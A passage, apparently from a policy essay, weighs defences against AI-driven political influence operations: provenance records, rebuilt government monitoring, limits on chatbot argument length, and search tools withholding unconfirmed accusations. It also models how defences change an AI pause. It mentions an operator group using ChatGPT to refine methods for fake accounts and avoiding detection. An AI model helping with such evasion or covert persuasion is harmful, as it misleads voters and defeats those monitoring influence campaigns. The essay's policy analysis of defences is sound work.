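Provenance tools attach a tamper-evident record to a photograph or video that shows where it came from and how people have edited it. They would help most with forgeries such as the video about James Talarico, but not with genuine articles that foreign accounts repost or with persuasive chatbots. A missing record can't prove that something is fake, because an honest witness may also have a video without one.

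Detecting influence operations takes money and access to data. The Clemson team had to rely largely on counts of posts because full data from X has become harder and more expensive to get. Jackson and Hendrix note that the United States has dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. Operators also study how to avoid detection. According to OpenAI, one group asked ChatGPT to polish a report on how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep backups and avoid looking coordinated. Rebuilding the monitoring offices that the American government has cut would probably take months and would not require a treaty.

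Companies could also hold a deployed model to roughly human length and speed when it argues for a political side. In the experiments, this removed the model's advantage over coached debaters, but it would disadvantage users who want a long, detailed answer. A simpler rule would stop search tools from repeating a new accusation against a candidate until a reliable source had confirmed it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the Talarico story without such confirmation.

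Limits on commercial chatbots can't restrict a model that an operator has downloaded. OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations already emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. Such limits would therefore do more to protect ordinary users from the chatbots they trust than to stop a well-funded government.

In the illustration, defences can make a longer pause worthwhile or replace part of it. If they cut the added hazard from 2% to 1% a year, the best wait rises from 4.9 years to 6.6, and the launch risk falls from 30% to 25%. If manipulation has instead halved the rate of progress, and defences restore half of what was lost, the wait for a 5% launch risk falls from 44 years to 29.

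Defences have a practical advantage over a longer pause because a country can build them without its rivals' agreement and without giving up its lead. A pause would help the people building them, since they could study models that had stopped changing, though they would still have to keep up with operators retraining open models. Governments would gain most by starting on defences before a pause, because campaigns to stop the pause would probably begin as soon as governments proposed it.
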